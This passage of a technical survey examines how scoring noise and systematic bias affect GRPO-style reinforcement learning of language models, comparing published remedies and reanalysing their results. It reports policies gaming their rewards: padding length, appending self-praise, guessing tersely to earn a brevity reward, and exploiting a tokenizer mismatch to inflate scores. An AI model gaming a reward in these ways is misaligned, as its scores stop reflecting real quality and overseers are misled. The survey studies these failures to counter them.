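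Their method estimates the flip rates and corrects the training signal for them. With existing reward models and estimated rates, it improved accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and up to 1.5 in programming. The rates are averages, so they can't be used to identify which verdicts are wrong. Estimating them also requires examples with known true answers. Developers can collect these for mathematics and code, but a graded score for a story has no flip rate to estimate.

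Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*, instead change how much each group counts. They multiply the observed advantage by a weight w, chosen to minimize the expected squared difference from the advantage that error-free scores would give. Both advantages have a variance of 1, so the best w is the correlation between them. For right-or-wrong scores, this w is the counterpart of σ_q / √(σ_q² + σ_e²).

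If every score has the same chance p of being flipped, a group with an observed success rate of r̄ has an estimated true rate of t = (r̄ − p)/(1 − 2p), and the weight is

w = (1 − 2p)·√(t(1 − t)) / √(r̄(1 − r̄))

With p at 0.15 and groups of eight, a group with four correct answers gets a weight of 0.70 and one with two correct answers gets 0.57. A single success in eight is a rate of 12.5%, which is below p, so t and the weight are both zero. The weight is also zero with seven successes. This prevents a single flipped score in a lopsided group from influencing the policy, but it also discards a real first success on a hard problem.

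Shen and colleagues tested the method, called S-GRPO, only on mathematics. When they flipped 20% of scores at random, ordinary GRPO showed no meaningful learning in the first 100 steps, while S-GRPO kept improving. Without added flips, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 49.7% accuracy over four tests with S-GRPO, 46.3% with GRPO, and 47.3% with Dr. GRPO, which drops the division. These averages use the three best checkpoints from each run, which favours lucky peaks in every method.

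Other results suggest that flips harm GRPO less. According to Xin's summary, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* found that adding up to 15% noise lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. The two findings need not conflict, since the flip rates differ and 100 steps is a short run. On right-or-wrong tasks, moderate random error may mainly delay learning rather than prevent it.

### One extreme score

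A reward model occasionally produces a score far outside its usual range, so its random errors do not always follow a bell curve. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) shows that as one such score grows, its own advantage approaches √(G − 1), every other advantage in the group approaches −1/√(G − 1), and the differences among the other advantages disappear.

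Suppose seven stories score 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and an eighth, which deserves 0.6, scores 10.6 by mistake. The mistake shrinks the difference in advantage between the best and worst of the seven from 3.2 to 0.36. It also leaves both with negative advantages and gives the eighth story an advantage of +2.63.

Dropping the division preserves the gap of 1.2 between the best and worst of the seven, but then the mistaken score gets an advantage of +8.75, seven times that gap. Replacing the mean with a median does not solve the problem either. Li, Tian and colleagues prove that if all responses share one divisor, either the extreme advantage grows without limit or the contrast among the others vanishes. They therefore estimate a centre that resists outliers and pass each score's distance u from it through a function that limits large values:

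χ(u) = u / √(1 + (u/κ)²)

Small distances hardly change, while large ones level off at κ. Only then does the method divide by the group's spread.

In mathematics training with a reward model, the complete method raised average accuracy on five tests by 3.97 points over three runs, but it also changes how the program combines token probabilities. Repairing the scores alone raised the average by 1.00 point, with no gain on one test and a loss on another.

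The researchers also trained models to summarize government reports, a task with no single right answer. The complete method raised all three ROUGE scores, which measure word overlap with a reference summary, by 0.009 to 0.024 on one model and 0.001 to 0.008 on another. These results come from single runs and don't separate the effects of the two repairs, and word overlap is a weak measure of a summary's quality. The method also still divides by a measure of spread, so a group of equally good responses with no outlier still gets a full-sized update.

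### Scoring twice, or not at all

Averaging m scores of the same response reduces the variance of the random error to σ_e²/m. If the standard deviation of quality is a third of the error's, averaging nine scores per response makes the two equal and raises the chance that the advantage has the right sign from 0.63 to 0.84.

Whether this is worth the cost depends on the price of a score compared with the price of a response. If writing a response costs c_w, scoring it once costs c_s, and the program only subtracts the mean, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is to score each response about

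m = (σ_e / σ_q)·√(c_w / c_s)

times. With an error three times as large as the spread of quality, that means three scores if writing and scoring cost the same, and six if writing costs four times as much. When scoring is the expensive part, the money is better spent on more responses.

When all the responses in a group are equally good, averaging repeated scores shrinks the error, but dividing by the group's spread then scales the remaining error back up to full size. Averaging also can't remove an error that recurs every time the judge scores the same text. Gemini-3-Flash's scores had a variance of 1.72 across rewordings of medium-quality plans for five travellers, even though it always gave identical text the same score. A developer could average the scores of several paraphrases of a travel plan, but this would make no sense for a poem, because the wording is part of what the judge should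 assess.

Different judges may also make correlated errors. Xin cites Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), in which a panel of nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

The remaining option is to skip any group whose scores vary no more than error would explain. The developer can estimate the standard deviation of the error, σ_e, by scoring some responses repeatedly. With groups of eight and normally distributed errors, a cutoff of 1.42σ_e for the group's standard deviation (computed with G − 1) skips 95% of the groups whose responses are equally good. But it also skips about 57% of the groups in which the standard deviation of quality equals σ_e, and about 10% of those in which it is twice σ_e.

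A gentler version multiplies each group's normalised advantages by an estimate of their correlation with quality:

w = √(max(0, 1 − σ_e²/s²))

where s is the group's observed standard deviation, again computed with G − 1. With σ_e at 0.05, the group (0, 0.5, 1) keeps 99.5% of its update and the group (0.45, 0.5, 0.55) loses all of it. This carries Shen and colleagues' weighting over to graded scores. Their own experiments covered only right-or-wrong answers, and neither they nor Weng and colleagues trained a policy with averaged scores or with a threshold based on a judge's measured error.

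## When does scoring error change what the model learns to write?

A systematic bias in scoring is a repeatable error tied to a feature of the response. Unlike random error, which pushes the policy in a different direction each time, it pushes the policy the same way in every group, so even a tiny bias can build up into a consistent pattern in what the model writes.

### A hundredth of a point per hundred words

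Suppose a policy writes four equally good ferry stories, and the judge adds 0.01 points for every hundred words.

| Length in words | Score | Advantage, mean subtracted | The same, after division by the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7.00 | −0.015 | −1.34 |
| 400 | 7.01 | −0.005 | −0.45 |
| 500 | 7.02 | +0.005 | +0.45 |
| 600 | 7.03 | +0.015 | +1.34 |

The standard deviation of the scores is about 0.011, so spread normalisation multiplies the advantages by 89. The last column would be the same if the judge added a whole point per hundred words. The scores differ only because of length, so length determines the entire advantage.

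The update makes longer stories more likely. If the stories in the next group run from 400 to 700 words, or even from 1,000 to 1,300, they get the same four advantages. When the average story has grown from 450 to 1,150 words, the average score has risen by only 0.07, which a developer watching the training curve could easily miss.

Over 100 such groups, the longest story's advantages add up to +134. If the scores contained only random error, the total would typically be about 10 in either direction. A judge with both the length bias and a random error of 0.05 gives the longest story an average advantage of about +0.32, or +32 over 100 groups, which is still well above the typical total from random error alone. Averaging four scores per story would nearly double this advantage, because it reduces the random error but not the bias.

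Without the division, training still favours longer stories because their expected score is higher, but a KL penalty can limit the effect. With β at 0.04, the standard RLHF solution raises the probability of a 600-word story relative to a 300-word one to about 2.1 times its value under the reference model. Stories should also stop growing once another hundred words lowers the quality part of the score by more than 0.01 points.

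### Rising scores, worse answers

Reward hacking is a rise in the training score without the improvement that the score was meant to measure. Detecting it requires a second measure of quality. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann et al., 2026) used a larger model's preferences as a stand-in for the truth. The larger model labelled pairs of responses, a smaller reward model learned from the labels, and the policy trained on the smaller model's scores. The larger model then judged the policy's responses. The tasks were summarising forum posts (TL;DR) and following general instructions (AlpacaFarm).

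The policies were trained with Dr. GRPO, which does not divide advantages by the spread of scores in the group. On TL;DR, the scores given by the smaller model kept rising after those given by the larger model had started to fall. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the smaller model's accuracy on the policy's own summaries dropped towards 50%, and more advantages had the wrong sign. Larger groups did not help, since they only give a steadier average of the same mistaken scores. With groups of 4, 8 and 16, the smallest policy beat human-written summaries in 26%, 21% and 23% of comparisons.

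Their remedy, SignCert-PO, estimates how easily each advantage could change sign. The last step of a reward model multiplies a list of features, h, by a list of weights. For response j, the smallest change in those weights that would flip the sign of the advantage is

Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖

where h̄ is the group's average list of features and ‖h_j − h̄‖ is the response's distance from it. The method then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j, where ε is the size of the error to guard against.

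Suppose two responses both have an advantage of +0.3 but lie at distances of 0.5 and 2 from the group's average features, so their values of Δ are 0.6 and 0.15. With ε at 0.2, the first advantage shrinks to +0.2 and the second becomes −0.1, so the update makes the second response less likely even though the reward model scored it above average. Such reversals are common by design. In the test of group sizes, the method set ε high enough to reverse the sign of the advantage for 40% of the responses in each batch.

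These are the percentage win rates against human-written responses, as judged by the larger model. The last column gives the best of three rival methods.

| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | Dr. GRPO | SignCert-PO | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 60.0 | 47.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 66.0 | 78.3 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 72.0 | 69.1 |
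| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 91.2 | 90.0 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 48.6 | 38.3 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 50.8 | 48.6 |

On AlpacaFarm, Dr. GRPO left both policies worse than before training. SignCert-PO beat it in five of the six settings, but the margin was small for the larger Qwen model on TL;DR. Some of the results for the competing methods come from single runs. With a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.001), quality collapsed under both Dr. GRPO and SignCert-PO. The researchers used the larger model's judgments to choose each method's settings, and no human readers checked the results.

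SignCert-PO suits weak preferences like the one in the length example, where the advantage is small compared with the differences between the stories. But if a reward model strongly and consistently favors long answers, Δ will be large and the method would treat its scores as reliable.

### A second opinion before the average

Another way to catch an undeserved score is to compare it with a second one. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores each response twice and gives it less influence when the training score is much higher than the second score.

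In their experiment on medical questions, GPT-4o-mini checked each answer against a rubric, and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite rated the same answer without the rubric. The policy trained on the rubric score. If D is the rubric score minus the second score, each answer's weight was

w = exp(−2·max(0, D/0.1 − 1.645))

An answer whose rubric score is 0.1 higher keeps its full weight. The weight falls to 0.49 when the gap is 0.2 and to 0.07 when the gap is 0.3.

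STAR-GRPO applies these weights before it estimates the group's centre. Suppose seven answers score 0 and an eighth gets a high score with a weight of 0.07. Ordinary GRPO gives each of the seven an advantage of −0.38, and shrinking the eighth answer's advantage afterwards does not change that. With STAR-GRPO, the seven advantages stay within 0.01 of zero. The method also multiplies every advantage by the group's average weight, so a group of doubtful scores produces a small update.

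Tian and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with groups of 16 and had a third judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the outcome.

| Measure | GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge's score | 0.564 | 0.549 |
| Independent judge's score | 0.271 | 0.317 |
| Criteria that only the training judge credited | 24.6% | 22.0% |

STAR-GRPO lowered the training score and raised the independent score, as expected if it reduced reward hacking, but most of the gap between the two scores remained. It also used a second judge during training, which GRPO did not. A run that averaged the two judges' scores would show whether the weighting itself helped.

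The same study tested a software exploit on conversational prompts from WildChat. The reward model decoded the policy's token IDs with its own vocabulary, so it scored different text from what a user would see. GRPO raised this score from −1.9 to 9.6, above the 8.9 that reference answers received, while the responses grew to the 2,048-token limit. STAR-GRPO raised the score of the correctly decoded text from 3.1 to 4.9. But it also trained on that text in this test, and its average weight stayed above 0.98, so most of the protection probably came from scoring the right text.

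Tian and colleagues prove that comparing two scores cannot reveal an error that raises both equally. If both judges add 0.01 points per hundred words, they agree, and the comparison does not reduce the length bias.

### Adding a reward for brevity

A developer who notices that responses are getting longer might add a reward for short ones. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested combined rewards like this in mathematics and programming, where an answer key or a test suite reveals any loss of correctness. In one experiment, Qwen3-4B received one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens.

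| Training reward | At least one of four attempts correct | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Correctness and brevity, equal weights | 22.0% | 9 |
| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 21.3% | 9 |
| Equal weights, no division by the spread | 21.2% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 58.1% | 175 |

When the two rewards were added together, the policy learned to state a guess and stop. Asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, a smaller model answered 1 without working, although the correct answer is 4.

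The policy learns to favour the easier reward because it can earn it every time. In a simplified model, Li, Woo and colleagues compare a behaviour that always earns the brevity point with one that aims for correctness. If the brief response is also correct 10% of the time, it averages 1.1 points. If the careful response is correct 91% of the time and brief 10% of the time, it averages 1.01. Training on the sum then favours the brief response, even though it is usually wrong.

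Because of spread normalisation, a small weight on brevity offers little protection. Suppose all eight answers to a hard question are wrong and two of them are short. With a brevity weight of 0.1, the short answers score 0.1 and the others score 0. Dividing by the spread gives the short answers an advantage of +1.73, the same as two correct answers would get among six wrong ones. A weight of 0.001 would give the same result. Dr. GRPO drops this division, so a smaller weight gives a smaller advantage, but the main comparison tested it only with equal weights and does not show whether a small weight would be safe.

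The last row of the table shows the researchers' own method, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), which gives 0 for any wrong answer, 0.5 for a correct but long one and 1 for a correct and short one. To choose which reward gets priority, they train briefly on each reward alone and pick the one that changes the policy least. This always selected correctness in their experiments, but they caution that a reward that changes the policy little may not match what people want. A story has no correctness check to put first, so a developer would have to prioritize a learned quality score that the policy can also exploit.

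### Preference rewards in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's researchers dealt with reward hacking partly by limiting how long the policy trained on learned preferences. They used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, in two stages of reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the second stage ran for 1,700 steps and used preference rewards only in the last 400, because more steps with them "may lead to reward hacking". Mathematics, code and logic problems kept rule-based rewards throughout, because the researchers had found learned reward models vulnerable to hacking in large-scale training. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), adds that preference rewards were feasible only after the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust enough.

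The researchers also tried to keep bias out of the reward model for helpfulness. They had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare each pair of responses four times, with the order randomised, and kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. They made sure preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths across the dataset, which targets the bias in the ferry example.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the model also judged open-ended answers during its own training, with its votes used as feedback. Taking the majority of six votes raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 87.0% to 89.6%. Like averaging, voting does not remove a preference that affects every vote.

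*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the journal version of the R1 report, compares the model before and after the final stage of training. Its score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a language model judges answers to general prompts. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. DeepSeek-V3 had labelled the reward model's training pairs using a prompt in the Arena-Hard format, so part of the gain on that benchmark may come from similar standards for judging answers. The final stage also combined preference rewards with rule-based ones, and these scores can't separate their effects.

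Stopping early is easy, but the best stopping point depends on the reward model and the policy, and finding it requires a measure of quality outside the training score. Early stopping also leaves the bias in place until training ends. In Ono and colleagues' runs on the smallest model, Dr. GRPO at its best stopping point was still worse than SignCert-PO at the end of training.

### Fewer kinds of story

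Training can also narrow what a policy writes without any scoring error. Suppose the policy ends half of its ferry stories with a quiet departure and half with a farewell party, and the judge scores the quiet ending slightly higher. Each update makes the party ending rarer. Once it appears in only 5% of stories, about 66% of groups of eight don't include it, and at 1%, about 92% don't. GRPO can only reinforce what the policy samples, so those groups can't reinforce the party ending.

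The scorer then has to choose between eight quiet endings, which is harder. Jiang and colleagues found that one model's answers to the same open-ended query are already very alike. A bias that hardly mattered early in training can also dominate later, when the answers are closer in quality. In the length example, the correlation between length and advantage is only 0.11 if the standard deviation of quality is 0.1, but it rises to 0.75 if that standard deviation falls to 0.01 while lengths vary as before.

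Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, add a reward for variety within the group. Their method, PPR-GDE, trains models to play characters in conversation. Each response gets

s_i = R_i^pair + λ·R_i^div

The first term comes from comparing responses in pairs. A judge sees each pair twice, once in each order, and the program discards the pair if the judge contradicts itself. To discourage padding, the program makes a winner's reward inversely proportional to its length, so if the shortest winner has 200 words, a 400-word winner gets half as much.

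The second term measures how far a response's meaning lies from the average meaning of a small subgroup. The program rescales these distances so that the most typical response gets 0 and the most unusual gets 1. Like spread normalisation, this rescaling could turn trivial differences into large rewards, so the program sets all the diversity rewards in a subgroup to 0 when the responses are too similar.

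To measure variety, Cao and colleagues sorted responses into clusters of similar meaning and counted the clusters.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | PPR-GDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.28 | 1.98 | 2.27 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.08 | 2.39 | 3.02 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3.53 | 1.39 | 2.04 |

PPR-GDE produced 15% to 47% more clusters than GRPO, but every model's output was less varied after training than before. PPR-GDE also scored higher than GRPO at all three model sizes for staying in character.

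In the 3-billion-parameter version, removing only the diversity term lowered the number of clusters from 2.27 to 1.84, raised the score for basic response quality from 2.60 to 2.81, and barely changed the score for speaking in character. Keeping the term but replacing the comparisons with single scores raised the number of clusters to 7.67 and lowered the character score from 4.99 to 4.22. A policy can evidently earn a diversity reward by speaking out of character. The quality scores came from automatic judges, so they do not show whether people found the characters more interesting.

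Gao and colleagues also rewarded quality and diversity together, but their model's answers stayed varied only after they corrected GRPO's advantage formula. PPR-GDE uses the standard formula, so some of its diversity reward may also make answers less varied.

### When users want one style

Less variety is sometimes the goal. A company may want every customer-service reply in the same polite tone, and a hospital may want every discharge summary to follow the same order. In these cases, a diversity reward would encourage the policy to depart from what its users need.

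DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which made the text hard to read. When training its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this slightly lowered the model's performance, but the researchers kept it because people prefer the more readable text.

A program can count the words, and the reward cannot rise above 1. Once every response in a group is entirely in the target language, this reward is the same for all of them and no longer affects their advantages. The length bias in the ferry example has no upper limit, so a longer story always scores higher.

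## Do rankings and head-to-head comparisons give a better signal?

Spread normalisation lets a bias of a hundredth of a point determine an entire GRPO update, so several research teams have stopped training on the scores themselves. They use only the order of the responses, or ask a judge which of two is better, assuming that a judge can often pick the better story even when it can't tell how much better it is. The simplest of these methods reuses an ordinary reward model's scores, and the most demanding shows a judge all the responses in the group at once.

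Their forerunner is self-play preference optimisation, which Swamy, Dann and colleagues proposed in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). The policy writes several responses to a prompt, a preference model compares them with one another, and each response's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Like Nash learning, the method aims for a policy that no other policy beats, even when preferences are circular.

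### Ranks from an ordinary reward model

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, start from the fact that reward models learn from choices between pairs. They argue that such a model is better at ordering responses than at measuring the distances between them. Their method, Group Ordinal Policy Optimization, sorts the scores in a group and gives the response in place k the advantage

A = 2 − (k − 1)·4/(G − 1)

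The best response gets +2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced between them. In a group of eight, the scores from best to worst are +2, +1.43, +0.86, +0.29, −0.29, −0.86, −1.43 and −2. The method needs no new judge and no head-to-head comparisons.

Using ranks limits the effect of an occasional extreme score. In the earlier example of seven ordinary scores and a mistaken 10.6, GRPO shrank the difference in advantage between the best and worst of the seven to 0.36. With GOPO, the difference is 3.43, and the response with the mistaken score gets an advantage of +2, the same as any other first-place response.

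When scores are nearly equal, GOPO can amplify errors in their order. The four ferry stories that scored 7.00, 7.01, 7.02 and 7.03 because of their length get advantages of −2, −0.67, +0.67 and +2 from GOPO, while GRPO's advantages for them ranged from −1.34 to +1.34. GOPO removes the dependence on the reward model's scale, but it doesn't correct errors in the order. Choi and colleagues intend it to amplify "even small but reliable ordinal differences", but small differences between similar stories are often unreliable.

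The formula also doesn't handle ties, which are common when a judge scores stories out of ten. The program must break each tie somehow, so two stories with the same score receive different advantages.

Choi and colleagues used GOPO and GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summarisation and chat, with groups of eight responses. They used GPT-5 to compare the two methods' responses after the same number of training steps. For the largest model, results cover eight points in training and three levels of sampling randomness, and GOPO won 52% to 61% of the summary comparisons in all 24 cases. On chat prompts it won 46% to 59%, falling below half in five cases. GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation score in roughly half as many steps, and at that point it won 50% to 53% of comparisons with the final GRPO model.

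Part of this speed may come from larger updates. GOPO's squared advantages average

4(G + 1) / (3(G − 1))

which is 1.71 for a group of eight, while GRPO's average 1. Choi and colleagues derive this figure and connect it with a faster rise in KL divergence from the reference model. A fair test would multiply GRPO's advantages by √1.71, or about 1.31, or would compare the two policies at the same KL divergence instead of the same step. The paper reports neither. How much the factor matters depends on the optimiser. Adam, a common choice, divides each parameter's gradient by its recent size, which cancels most of a constant multiplier. Larger advantages would still weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward.

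### One opponent, drawn at random

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the reward model with a judge that compares two texts. The judge writes principles for the task, criticises both texts and gives each a score from 0 to 10. For each prompt, the training method, Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), picks one of the group's responses at random as a temporary reference. The judge compares the others with it, so a group of 16 needs 15 comparisons. A response that outscores the reference gets an advantage of +1, and any other response gets −1.

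The advantages depend heavily on which response is drawn as the reference. If it is the fifth-best of 16 stories, the four better ones all get +1, and the sixth-best gets the same −1 as the worst. An unusually strong or weak reference would give nearly every response the same advantage, so BRPO discards a group when the average advantage is above 0.6 or below −0.6. If the judge ranked all 16 stories perfectly, BRPO would discard the group whenever the reference was in the top four or the bottom three, which is 44% of the time.

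Jia and colleagues state that BRPO's advantages average zero and so need no normalisation. This is nearly right if each pair gets one verdict and there are no ties. Either member of a pair is equally likely to be the reference, so the better one is as likely to get +1 as the worse one is to get −1. But the reference cannot outscore itself, so it gets −1 under the formula as written. In a group of 16, this lowers the average to −1/16 before the program discards any groups.

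The claim fails when the judge scores two responses as tied or contradicts itself. BRPO can collect several votes on each pair, and a response must win all of them to get +1. If the two votes on a pair differ 20% of the time, the average advantage falls to −0.25.

This shift is largest for responses on which the judge's votes split most often, so it doesn't cancel out of the expected update as a constant shift would. Suppose one story wins 40% of its comparisons, loses 40% and gets a split vote, scored as −1, in the rest. Its average advantage is −0.2. Another story that wins half and loses half averages 0, so training favours it, although the judge's votes give no evidence that it is better. Scoring split votes as 0 would remove the problem. Jia and colleagues leave the choice between 0 and −1 as an open question.

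They trained Qwen3-32B-Base, a model with no instruction training, mainly on Chinese writing prompts. One run used BRPO and the pairwise judge, and another used GRPO and a scalar reward model. They then scored responses to 211 user queries with a separate reward model trained on human annotations.

| Measure | GRPO with scalar model | BRPO with pairwise judge |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer's accuracy, cultural and creative writing | 64.7% | 57.5% |
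| Scorer's accuracy, everyday writing | 62.8% | 54.8% |
| Trained policy, 211 user queries | 2.83 | 3.84 |
| Trained policy, WritingBench | 8.87 | 8.29 |

The less accurate scorer produced the better policy on the user queries. The policy trained with the scalar model had learned to append praise of its own work. These passages were seven times as long as those in BRPO's responses, and some of the policy's early responses were gibberish. It still scored higher than BRPO's policy on WritingBench, where a language model grades the responses.

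The two runs differ in both the judge and the training formula, so the improvement could come from the written critiques, from judging two texts together, or from limiting every advantage to +1 or −1. A run with the pairwise judge's win rates and ordinary GRPO would help separate these causes.

Human readers saw less difference. The researchers repeated the comparison with a model that had already learned from example responses. On 166 prompts, readers preferred BRPO's response 28 times and GRPO's 18 times, and called the other 120 equal. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance nearly one time in five.

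### Every pair in the group

One random opponent gives a crude measure of quality, so another option is to compare every response with every other. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, do this for a model that generates images from text. Each image's reward is its win rate:

w_i = (number of other images that image i beats) / (G − 1)

They want to avoid the "illusory advantage" that dividing by the spread of scores creates between nearly identical images. In their experiments, training on one reward model made images oversaturated, and training on another made them unnaturally dark while the scores kept rising.

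Wang and colleagues argue that win rates solve this because they spread out between 0 and 1. But their method still divides the win rates by the group's standard deviation, so the wider spread does not change the size of the update.

The win rates do contain useful information that the division removes. If a judge orders G responses consistently, their numbers of wins run from G − 1 down to 0, with a variance of (G² − 1)/12. If the responses are equally good and the judge in effect tosses a coin for each pair, the variance averages (G − 1)/4. The ratio of the second figure to the first is

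3 / (G + 1)

If the program only subtracted the mean, a group of eight that the judge could not order would have a third of the squared advantages of a group that it ordered cleanly. For a group of 16, the figure is 18%. With win rates, updates that come from guesswork would therefore be smaller, but dividing by the spread brings them back to full size.

This protection works only when the judge's verdicts are inconsistent. If a judge always picks the longer of two equally good stories, it ranks all eight consistently by length, and the group looks as informative as any other.

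On UniGenBench, a test of whether images match detailed prompts, the model scored 61.30 before training, 63.62 after training with the best pointwise reward model and 69.46 after Pref-GRPO. The gain over pointwise training was larger for legible text within images, where the score was 34.44 with the pointwise reward model and 47.13 with Pref-GRPO. The two runs used different reward models, so the result does not isolate the effect of comparing images. The benchmark also differs from judging stories because many of its questions have definite answers, such as whether a sign contains the right words.

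### A knockout tournament

Comparing all pairs takes much more computation as groups grow. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a method that needs less computation for agents, which are models that call software tools over many steps to plan a trip or research a report. They wanted to avoid "discriminative collapse", in which similar responses get scores so close together, for instance between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1, that the judge's error hides the real differences.

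To show this, they had a judge score one group of responses repeatedly. Repeated scores of the same response varied about as much as scores of different responses. The observed differences between responses already include the judge's error, so if the two kinds of variation were exactly equal, almost none of the spread would come from quality. The demonstration covers only one example query, so it does not establish how common the problem is.

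ArenaRL ranks a group in two stages. The policy first writes an anchor response by choosing the most probable token at every step, then samples the other responses. The judge compares each of these with the anchor, and the resulting scores set the seeding for a knockout tournament in which the top seed meets the bottom seed. The round a response reaches determines its rank, and average scores from its earlier matches break ties. ArenaRL then converts the ranks to evenly spaced values from 1 to 0 and applies GRPO's usual normalisation.

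In every match, the judge scores both responses twice, once in each order, and the program adds up each response's scores. The two stages take 2(G − 1) matches.

Zhang and colleagues compared this design with four others on travel planning, using groups of eight. The policy was an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on example plans. Two language models judged its plans against baseline plans from strong commercial models, and its initial win rate was 16.4%.

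| Design | Matches, group of 8 | Matches, group of 16 | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each response against the anchor | 7 | 15 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system: responses with equal records meet | 12 | 32 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 30 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 120 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout came within half a point of the win rate from comparing all pairs, using half as many matches. In a group of 16, it would need only a quarter as many. But the test had 250 prompts, so chance alone could move each win rate by about 6 points either way. The test therefore can't show that the knockout ranks as well as comparing all pairs, or even that it beats double elimination.

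A knockout is also sensitive to single mistakes. If the second-best of 16 responses loses its first match because of a wrong verdict, it can finish no higher than ninth, and its advantage becomes −0.11. When the judge compares all pairs, the same mistake changes the result of one of the response's 15 comparisons.

With groups of 16, ArenaRL reached 41.8% on travel planning, while GRPO with pointwise scores stayed at 16.4%, no better than before reinforcement learning. On three writing benchmarks, the average score was 72.2 before reinforcement learning, 73.6 with GRPO and 80.3 with ArenaRL. On research reports, ArenaRL's win rate was 64.3% and GRPO's was 25.2%, but the researchers counted only valid reports, and the model trained with GRPO produced only 17 valid reports in 100 attempts.

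### Did comparison cause the gain?

ArenaRL's judge was given the policy's reasoning and tool calls as well as the final answer, while the judge for GRPO and the other pointwise methods was given only the answer. The final evaluation of travel plans and research reports also took the reasoning into account, so ArenaRL trained the policy on qualities that counted in the test and that GRPO's judge had no access to.

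A follow-up paper, *ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), makes it possible to partly separate the two effects. It reports results for Writing-Zero's and Pref-GRPO's methods on the same travel tasks. In both cases the judge compared only final answers.

| Method | What the judge saw | Win rate on travel planning |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | One final answer | 16.4% |
| Writing-Zero's method | Two final answers, one from a random reference | 25.8% |
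| Pref-GRPO | Two final answers, for every pair | 32.2% |
| ArenaRL, original run | Two full records, in a tournament | 41.8% |

Comparing final answers alone doubled GRPO's win rate. The further rise to 41.8% may come from including the working in the comparison, but the evidence for this is weaker because it combines results from two papers. In the follow-up paper, ArenaRL reached 35.9%, but without the training on example plans.

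Pref-GRPO also used far more computation for judging than GRPO. For eight prompts with 16 responses each, it made 960 judge calls and used 3.87 million tokens, while GRPO made 128 calls and used 0.29 million. GRPO could have made a similar number of calls by scoring every response seven or eight times, and averaging those scores would have reduced the random error. Neither paper reports such a run, so the results show that pairwise judging beats a single score per response, but not that it beats averaging scores from a similar number of calls.

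The tournament is more efficient on this measure. ArenaRL used 240 calls and 1.52 million tokens for the same eight prompts. That count includes only one call per match, not the second call with the order reversed.

Another concern is that Qwen3-Max, the judge during ArenaRL's training, was also one of the two judges in the evaluation. People agreed with the automatic evaluations 73.9% of the time, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out shared bias. The follow-up offers stronger evidence, since the gain there does not seem to depend on training and testing with the same judge. ArenaFlow had a win rate of 56.8% when trained with GPT-5 as the judge, which belongs to neither evaluator's model family, compared with 55.4% when trained with Qwen3-Max.

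ArenaFlow goes beyond ranking. When the judge picks a winner, it also names the steps that decided the match, and the program gives those steps extra credit:

A_step = A + max(A, 0)·g

Here A is the response's advantage from the tournament, and g, between 0 and 1, measures how often the judge named the step, with later rounds counting more. A decisive step in a successful plan can receive up to twice the advantage of the steps around it, whereas GRPO gives every step the same advantage. The judge also writes reusable strategies, which the program inserts into later prompts.

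Removing the step credit from ArenaFlow lowered its win rate on travel planning from 55.4% to 48.6%, and removing the stored strategies, which give the model advice in the prompt, lowered it to 41.2%. Much of ArenaFlow's lead over ArenaRL therefore comes from that advice rather than from a better ranking.

### The whole group in one prompt

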